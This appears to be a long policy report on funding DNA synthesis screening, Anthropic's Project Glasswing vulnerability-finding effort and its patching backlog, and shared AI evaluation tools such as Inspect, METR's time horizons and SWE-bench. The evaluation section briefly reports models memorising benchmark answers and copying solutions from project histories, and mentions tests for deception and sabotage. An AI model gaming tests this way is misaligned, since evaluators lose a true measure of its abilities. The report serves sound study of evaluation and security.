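Laws in a few places alone would not be enough. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the EU 11%. Perfect compliance in all three would bring coverage to 69%, and more than a third of suppliers elsewhere would still have to screen orders to reach 80%. If only the United States and the EU had perfect compliance, more than two-thirds of the other suppliers, including China's, would have to screen. Outreach therefore still matters, especially to companies that new laws do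 not cover.

### From research grants to national law

The American government first promoted screening through its research grants. ASPR, a federal health agency, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's conditions. Suppliers could screen orders with commercial, free or in-house software, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

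The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it differs from the framework. Suppliers to federally funded scientists will need certification, which requires them to use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not authorised.

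An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Certification also reduces the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve, because federally funded scientists have to know which suppliers are certified.

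| Place | Measure | Whom it would cover | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All suppliers that sell to American customers | Pending in the Senate in November 2026 |
| United States | H.R. 10197, a bill on the same subject | NTI wants it merged with S. 3741 to cover every supplier | Pending in the House in November 2026 |
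| EU | Biotech Act | Suppliers, through screening rules in a wider biotechnology law | Proposed, with requirements likely in early 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Biological security strategy of 2025 | Suppliers, if a mandate follows | The government calls mandatory screening a priority |

Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* dates S. 3741 to January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools. New Zealand has introduced legislation too, and a California bill proposed similar requirements within the state. Gammack warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

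The American rules may also reach suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty, which fits the case of the German supplier. IBBIS is less certain, and says that suppliers in China, India, South Korea and Brazil may care less about American and European sales than it expects. Before the White House acted, IBBIS also estimated a chance of about 15% that none of the expected American, Californian and EU rules would be strict enough to motivate suppliers.

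### An update for AI-designed proteins

A supplier that screens today also has to keep its software current. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether suppliers' software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and the existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The team worked with the tools' makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

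The study is evidence of a gap in the screening software, but the tests took place on computers, and nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared, which gave defenders a head start.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered system, run with IBBIS, that controls who can get the sensitive data and methods. This made data that could have been a public good into a club good, though people are excluded for safety rather than revenue. The arrangement reduces the harm from publication while still letting people who maintain screening tools learn from the work. It also requires IBBIS to keep deciding whom to trust.

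In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio in November, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that advances in AI and biology already call for further changes to screening. They still expect screening to work well but admit it may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would shift their funding elsewhere. For now, IFP prioritizes getting more suppliers to screen over improving detection of AI-designed sequences, because even excellent software has no effect at a supplier that doesn't use it.

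### The dispute over mandates

Support for a legal requirement to screen DNA orders is unusually broad. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for one, together with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The DNA makers' support is informative because they would have to comply, though those that already screen would benefit from their rivals' higher costs.

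That benefit is one reason to worry about small suppliers. A large company can spread the cost of compliance staff and record-keeping over many orders, and it has more influence over how officials write the rules. Hopkins lists such regulatory capture among the risks. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that uniform standards would help prevent it, and points to the free tools already available. The argument is stronger for checking sequences than for checking customers, which costs more. Under the new American policy, it also depends on NIST verifying at least one free tool. A donor might do more for small suppliers by paying to get a free tool verified than by paying for a new one.

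Customers also pay part of the cost through higher prices, and screening delays honest research. IFP cites British research which found that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 of benefit per £1 spent, for a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. This implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The mandate would still break even if it prevented only 29% of the harm the analysis assumes it would prevent. But the benefit depends on the chance of a deliberate pandemic and on how much screening lowers it, and both are hard to estimate.

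Advocates of voluntary standards had a good argument when the industry was young. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly, and favored guidelines backed by government encouragement. Suppliers have now had a shared protocol for 17 years and free software for several, but most companies still do not belong to the consortium. More time is unlikely to help, because a supplier that skips the checks still saves money and may win the order.

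The worry that rules will change too slowly is still a good reason to write the duty to screen into law but leave the technical standards to an agency that can revise them. NTI wants Congress to require new rules within a year and a review every two years. The White House policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is a long time given how much AI protein design has changed since 2022. It also makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", so the standards that every certified supplier must meet could fall out of date if Congress does not fund updates.

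## Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software with AI

A report of a flaw in open-source software, such as a DNA screening tool, protects nobody until people act on it. In 2026 AI made such reports easy to produce, but the fixes still depended on a small number of maintainers, many of them volunteers. Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched that April, is a large test of what happens when flaws become much easier to find than to fix.

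Anthropic rated its model Claude Mythos Preview above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that other models would soon have similar abilities and attackers might use them, so defenders needed a head start. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

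It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF received $2.5 million of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation, which owns Log4j, received $1.5 million. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source projects. The credits can pay for a model to look for flaws or draft fixes, but not for a maintainer's time.

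### From a suspected flaw to a protected user

A flaw that the model finds has to pass through six steps before anyone is safer.

1. **Finding.** The model examines a project's code and lists a suspected flaw.
2. **Checking.** One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and rates how serious it is.
3. **Reporting.** The firm or Anthropic tells the maintainers privately.
4. **Fixing.** The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters, then write and test a change.
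5. **Release.** They publish a new version, often with a security notice.
6. **Installation.** Everybody who runs the software updates it.

Some maintainers ask for everything the model finds, and for them Anthropic skips the second step. The table compares the totals for 22 May with those that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list, except for the number of suspected flaws, which comes from Anthropic's own update.

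| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number without one has tripled. Some of these will never get a patch, because the report was wrong or the maintainers consider the flaw harmless. The figures for the two dates are also not quite comparable, because before the November update Anthropic stopped counting many reports that duplicated its own earlier ones (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

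Projects had patched a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws by May. Anthropic had then scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and projects had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period before a finder publishes the details. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

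### 217 fixes or 629?

The harshest assessment of the project, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anybody can check its count, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger contains a hash for each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing the text changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a flaw's details, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company has not rewritten them.

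The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. The counts below come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the 37,966 suspected flaws the model found, but most of those had never reached a maintainer. The fixes are 4.3% of the 5,083 entries that Anthropic had reported. That total is almost the same as the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, so the ledger and the dashboard seem to cover the same reports but give different counts of fixes.

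Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. He suspected careless record-keeping. Over the following two months, the ledger shows 15 new fixes and the dashboard 208, so the trend depends heavily on which source is used.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Garrity himself has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Catalogued flaws usually have patches. But nobody outside Anthropic can check all 629 yet. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that the company was asking people to trust it without giving details. The hashes only partly address that objection, because they prove when Anthropic wrote a report but not that the flaw in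 it is real.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, or about 0.5%. This is weak evidence that the flaws are unimportant, because attackers rarely use any given flaw. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), only about 200 of this year's 95,000 catalogued flaws, or about 0.2%, are on the American government's list of flaws under attack. VulnCheck keeps a separate list, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's 0.5% is not low next to 0.2%. A successful project would also produce a low figure, since it aims to fix flaws before attackers find them.

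### Owners with staff

Both counts cover flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. They leave out flaws that its partners found and fixed in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the entire ledger shows. In the first month, the partners together found over ten thousand serious flaws, but Anthropic did not publish how many they had fixed.

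Mozilla had enough programmers to handle AI-generated reports of flaws. In an earlier project with a weaker model, Anthropic was still checking its first reports when a Mozilla researcher told it to send everything at once, even findings it was unsure about. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of them in the next release. Businesses that scanned their own code with another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects largely because a company can fix its own code directly, while fixing an open-source flaw usually means waiting for a volunteer.

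The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that repair is the bottleneck in open-source projects. Flaws in a company's own code may be easier to fix, and partners had an incentive to publicise their successes. Still, 271 fixes in one release would be hard to explain if the model's findings were mostly worthless.

### Who checks the findings?

By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, 17% of the total, and confirmed 94% of them. They had averaged about 700 reviews a month since Anthropic began scanning with Mythos Preview in February, and at that pace the rest would take nearly four years. "Confirmed" covers flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so fewer than 94% of the reviewed findings lead to useful work.

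Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. By then Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). The service removes a delay, but maintainers now have to check the reports themselves.

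How much work the reports create depends on how many are right. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which security specialists assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. But the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine.

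If checking a report takes two hours, each useful report takes about 2.3 hours of checking at the test's success rate. For curl, the 25 decided reports would take 50 hours and produced six minor flaws, or more than eight hours per flaw. Both results can be right, because the specialists asked whether a finding met Anthropic's criteria, whereas curl's maintainers asked whether it put their users at risk. Curl also paid people to report flaws until January 2026, so people had probably already found the easier ones. One project is too few to estimate a general error rate, but it shows that the 94% is a poor guide to what a maintainer will accept.

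Severity ratings have a similar problem. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. A volunteer who prioritizes reports by Claude's ratings will spend a lot of time on flaws that could have waited.

OpenSSL has been much happier with the service. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially likes reports that include a working attack, because an engineer can confirm them immediately. OpenSSL also has paid staff to read the reports. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it leaves out projects like xz, which one tired volunteer maintained alone.

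### Seventy messages a month

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox was receiving about 70 reports and enquiries a month by August, up from about nine. It also quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who complained in May that Linux's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that the main difficulty used to be worthless AI-written reports, but that since the spring it has been the number of genuine ones.

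However, projects still receive bad reports. In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a maintainer of Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, estimates that the project closes 95% of the reports it receives without treating them as flaws. Many of those include a demonstration that runs. Someone still has to read each report and explain why it was rejected.

The duplicates matter to a funder because they raise p0 for discovery. If several researchers find the same flaw within weeks, paying one more to look for it achieves little. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, now release fixes more often because different researchers keep finding the same flaws. But attackers can presumably find these flaws too, which makes repairs more urgent. AI companies also have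 commercial reasons to pay for discovery, because it brings them far more publicity and customers than repair does.

A rough estimate suggests that repair would be affordable. Suppose all 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws need two days of work each, from engineers who cost $200,000 a year and work 230 days. The repairs would take 39 engineer-years and cost about $8 million. At five days each, they would cost $19 million, a fifth of the credits Anthropic offered at launch. But money is not the only constraint. An engineer who does not know a project's code may break it, and since the xz backdoor, maintainers have good reason to be wary of strangers who offer help.

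### Paying people to fix flaws

On 17 March, before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of these companies compete in AI, yet they paid into a common fund without a contract to prevent free-riding. The average contribution was under $2 million, a small sum for companies that all depend on open-source code. In the same announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps lead Linux development, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem. He was more hopeful about OpenSSF's staff, who can help maintainers sort through the reports.

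Alpha-Omega, which manages the fund with OpenSSF, has since paid for security engineers who work inside open-source communities. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, the programme began in May with six-month contracts and now has 26 engineers in 11 communities, including Linux, Rust and FreeBSD. The engineers check reports before maintainers see them, help write fixes, and handle emergencies. Because they stay with one community for months, its maintainers can get to know them.

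The clearest early result comes from Drupal, a system for building websites. It published 256 security notices from June to October, more than in the previous 30 months combined, so its monthly rate rose at least sixfold. Much of the increase must come from AI finding more flaws, but Drupal's volunteers would have struggled to process them alone. Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will check, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. It extrapolated that figure from two-week surveys, and the figure counts quick rejections as well as finished repairs, so it measures activity more than safety.

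Alpha-Omega has renewed the contracts for only another six months. The Core Infrastructure Initiative funded OpenSSL for three years after Heartbleed, and even that turned out to be a stopgap. The foundation behind the programming language Erlang says the work needs lasting funding. The number of catalogued flaws in its software rose from one in January to 80 in August.

Larger schemes followed in the summer.

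| Scheme | Announced | Organiser | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | May | IBM and Red Hat | Tested fixes for paying subscribers, also offered to the original projects |
| Athena | June | Chainguard, a software security company | Faster repair of open-source flaws |
| Akrites | June | Linux Foundation | Coordinated repair of open-source flaws |
| Gold Eagle | July | US government | A clearinghouse that collects reports and coordinates patches |

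Lightwell is by far the biggest effort, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to its owners. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* explains how it works. Without Lightwell, a bank that finds a flaw in an open-source library can repair its own copy, but it has to bear the whole cost and maintain the repair for years. With Lightwell, the bank reports the flaw to Red Hat, whose engineers write a fix for all subscribers and offer it to the library's maintainers. If the maintainers accept the fix, it becomes a public good. If they refuse or never answer, Red Hat keeps maintaining it for subscribers, as a club good.

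The subscriptions, like OpenSSL's support contracts, probably bring in steadier money than a grant would. But subscribers pay for repairs to software they know they use, so an obscure compression tool may get little attention. Chainguard is trying to fill part of that gap, and in May it committed $50 million and 100 engineers to open source. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wants the company to act as the maintainer of last resort for important projects that nobody looks after.

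If there are several clearinghouses, they can prevent duplicate reports only if most finders use the same one or the clearinghouses share what they receive. Otherwise a maintainer could get reports of the same flaw from Anthropic, a bank and a government programme, each with a different patch. Gold Eagle could coordinate these schemes, since it involves companies as well as the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Atlantic Council recommends that new efforts build on organisations that already do this work, such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, whose team of six is working through a backlog of about 450 reports.

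### Getting fixes installed

Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, then attack anyone who has not updated. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one group whose AI does this without human help. Delaying an update becomes riskier as attackers get faster.

Updates are often slow even when the repair is simple. In October 2026, Linux developers changed four lines of code to fix a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The fix was ready by mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, were still preparing it for their customers, according to Hackaday. Customers then have to install it, and Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that the 500 largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

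They also have far more patches to install. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in the first 11 months of 2026, or more than 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install fixes written by AI before its own engineers have finished testing them. Customers who do this get fixes sooner, but a fix may break something. Neither Anthropic's dashboard nor its ledger tracks whether users have installed the 629 patches, so at most 629 of these flaws have been fixed for all users.

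### One payer for the catalogue of flaws

Administrators cannot install every patch at once, and they use the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number, to track what needs patching. The number lets a researcher, a software supplier and a hospital's technician know that they are talking about the same flaw. Anybody can use the catalogue for free, and it becomes more useful as more people rely on it, so it is both a public good and a common standard.

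The US government pays for most of the catalogue, which MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs under a federal contract. In April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the catalogue's board responded by announcing a foundation that would end its dependence on a single sponsor.

The catalogue has continued past the end of that extension and is growing faster than ever. It added 88,601 entries between January and 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025, and the total for the year will probably reach about 100,000. A lapse now would therefore do more damage than one in 2025, and AI systems would keep reporting flaws to which nobody could assign catalogue numbers.

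A second funder would be worth having even if the first has no plans to leave. Suppose a sole funder has a 5% chance each year of failing to renew. Over ten years, the chance of at least one lapse is 40%. If two funders could each keep the catalogue going alone, and their decisions were unrelated, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. Two agencies of the same government would not give that protection, because one budget dispute could stop both.

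## Shared software for testing AI models

Just as the US government pays for most of the catalogue of software flaws, the UK government pays for Inspect, a shared tool that researchers use to test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, released Inspect in May 2024 for anyone to use. People still build on it more than two years later, but the tests they run with it stop being useful much sooner.

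### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The documentation for *Inspect*, UK AISI's testing software, divides an evaluation into three parts. Each run also produces a log.

1. **Dataset.** This is a table of questions or tasks, each with the right answer or with instructions for grading.
2. **Solver.** This program puts each task to the model. It may just pass on a question, or it may give the model tools and let it work through many steps.
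3. **Scorer.** This program grades the result by comparing text or by asking another model to judge.
4. **Log.** The log records what happened, so that other people can check it.

One example in the documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A model grades the answer because it may be too wordy for a simple comparison. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name.

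Testing agents takes much more software. A team needs an isolated place to run code the model writes, a way to track its use of each company's models, and computers for the models it hosts itself. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, every team that attempted serious evaluation built much of this from scratch. Inspect includes the isolated environments, connections to the main companies' models, standard tools for agents, and a program for reading logs.

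Two teams replaced their own frameworks with Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built Vivaria in 2023 and explains its switch in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, switched after a three-month trial. UK AISI quotes Apollo as saying Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves".

### Who built it and who uses it

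J.J. Allaire created Inspect while working at the institute. He had earlier worked on the popular open-source programs RStudio and Quarto, according to OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024). He has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools. The institute's own account of the project reports more than 240 code contributors but gives no budget or staff numbers.

UK AISI is still the named author of *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, while Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. UK AISI and Meridian probably both maintain it.

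A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains ready-to-run tests. It opened in November 2024 with dozens of tests (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Eight months later it had more than 70, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and the institute now counts more than 200.

Those totals are the institute's own, but the code is public, so anyone can check them. The institute also says that other governments have adopted Inspect, which is harder to check because it names none. It says that companies use the software too, but the only users it names are Apollo and METR, and neither is a frontier developer. There is separate evidence of use by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding application from September 2025, says that two CAISI staff sent detailed comments on the library to its maintainers.

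### Why a government could give it away

The institute needed software like Inspect for its own work, whether or not anyone else used it. This makes the users what Olson called a privileged group, one in which a single member gains enough to provide the good alone. Publishing the code adds only the cost of writing instructions and answering strangers' questions, say £200,000. A public body can justify that if everyone else gains more than £200,000 in total. A company has less reason to publish, because it would have to count some of its rivals' gain as its own loss.

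The institute also benefits from other people's use of Inspect. METR, which has built its own testing platform on Inspect, contributes code to the framework. Art O'Cathain, an engineer at the institute, told Arcadia that bug reports from the library's users had helped guide the framework's development.

Developers may also trust a tool more if no competitor owns it. Anthropic gave this reason in May 2026 when it handed Petri, its testing tool, to Meridian Labs. In Petri, one model acts out scenarios to see whether another deceives people or helps with harmful requests, and a third scores the transcripts.

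A donor who had offered to pay for Inspect in 2023 would probably have made little difference, because the institute would have built something similar anyway. Donors have been more useful for the library of tests.

### Keeping 90 tests working

The nonprofit Arcadia Impact ran the library under contract to the institute. In September 2025 it asked for money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. The institute's budget was tight, and the new contract, worth £53,000 for three months, paid for only 1.2. Arcadia Impact estimated that this would leave it with about a third less engineering time than it needed to answer bug reports and review contributions on schedule.

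It asked donors for $50,000 to make up the difference and got it. That brought the three-month budget to about £90,000, or £360,000 a year. The library then had about 90 tests, so this came to roughly £4,000 a year per test. Two of the donors thought a larger funder should take over. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Tests need this much attention partly because they depend on other software. When that software changes, a test may crash, or it may keep running and measure something slightly different without anyone noticing. Users told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust some of the tests and checked them again themselves, repeating work that a shared library should save each team.

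Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) shows how the library's current maintainer, a London nonprofit, limits its workload. It accepts code only from people it has approved and asks everyone else to report problems with a log attached. People who write new tests can list them in a register that links to their own code. This keeps the library manageable but leaves those people to maintain their tests, although Arcadia had promoted the library as an alternative to unmaintained research code.

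### A nonprofit that refuses the companies' money

Most of METR's income comes from donations. Its first large sum, about $17 million, came through a group of donors called the Audacious Project, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

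METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, writing as METR's head, said employees could give if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR discloses that the companies still give it free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw this access, so METR is not fully independent of the companies it studies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a different choice, which its *Support us* describes. It takes money from companies such as Google and made a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

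METR's rule limits its funding by excluding many people who understand the work and could afford to support it. Barnes wrote that a lack of funds partly held back METR's hiring, since AI companies offer such high salaries. The rule still seems right for an organisation that assesses those same companies. If a developer had paid for a reassuring result, readers would have reason to doubt it even if the measurement was done honestly.

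### When models outgrow the tasks

METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For the other tasks it estimates the time.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
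3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The method needs long tasks that the agent often fails. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest ones, the curve crosses 50% beyond them, where there are no data. This happened in 2026, even though METR had expanded its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On 8 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

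Replacing the tasks also gets more expensive as models improve. Paying three people $100 an hour to do each of 30 tasks that take 16 hours would cost METR $144,000. If horizons double every four months, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, and timing people on them would cost about $1.2 million. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

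Longer tasks alone will not fix the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

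METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. So people still have to devise the replacement evaluations, although models can help with much of the programming.

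### Two coding tests in five months

A test can also fail because models have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and has to repair the code, which is then checked by hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers routinely reported their models' scores on it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also recall details of some problems or their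 original fixes, so their training data had included this material.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Almost no fair problems were left unsolved, so a higher score could just as well mean that a model had memorized more answers as that it had become more capable.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

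An auditor outside OpenAI had also found many of these faults and judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, according to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks, and few academic teams could pay for those 1,430 reviews.

OpenAI now wants experts to write new tests and keep them private. Secrecy slows leaks, but it turns a public good into a club good. It also makes errors harder to find, since the LessWrong author could audit only the published tasks. METR has a reasonable compromise, which is to keep some tasks private but publish its results and the code that analyses them. It also does not sell the models it tests.

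### Who pays for the next test?

| | Framework | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Inspect | SWE-bench Verified, METR's tasks |
| What makes it outdated | New kinds of models and tools | Better models, leaked answers, changes in other software |
| How long it has lasted | In use since May 2024 | 18 months for SWE-bench Verified, about five for OpenAI's support of SWE-Bench Pro |
| Who pays | The UK government, users who contribute code, small grants | Donors, governments, developers and investors |

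A government user depends on Inspect, so its basic upkeep looks fairly secure, but some useful additions still rely on small grants. In the Manifund proposal *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a programmer asked for $10,000 to fund his next month of work. Meridian Labs had already used his code in two packages.

Tests have a wider range of funders, but few promise to pay for replacements. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave grants to the makers of SWE-bench and of another popular test, ARC Prize (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*). Developers sell coding tools, so they have commercial reasons to pay for coding tests. They have less reason to pay for a public test of whether their models would sabotage safety research, so a donor's money probably makes more difference there. If a test lasts 18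 months, a funder who wants three years of measurements should budget for two tests from the start.

### Shared errors and help for developers

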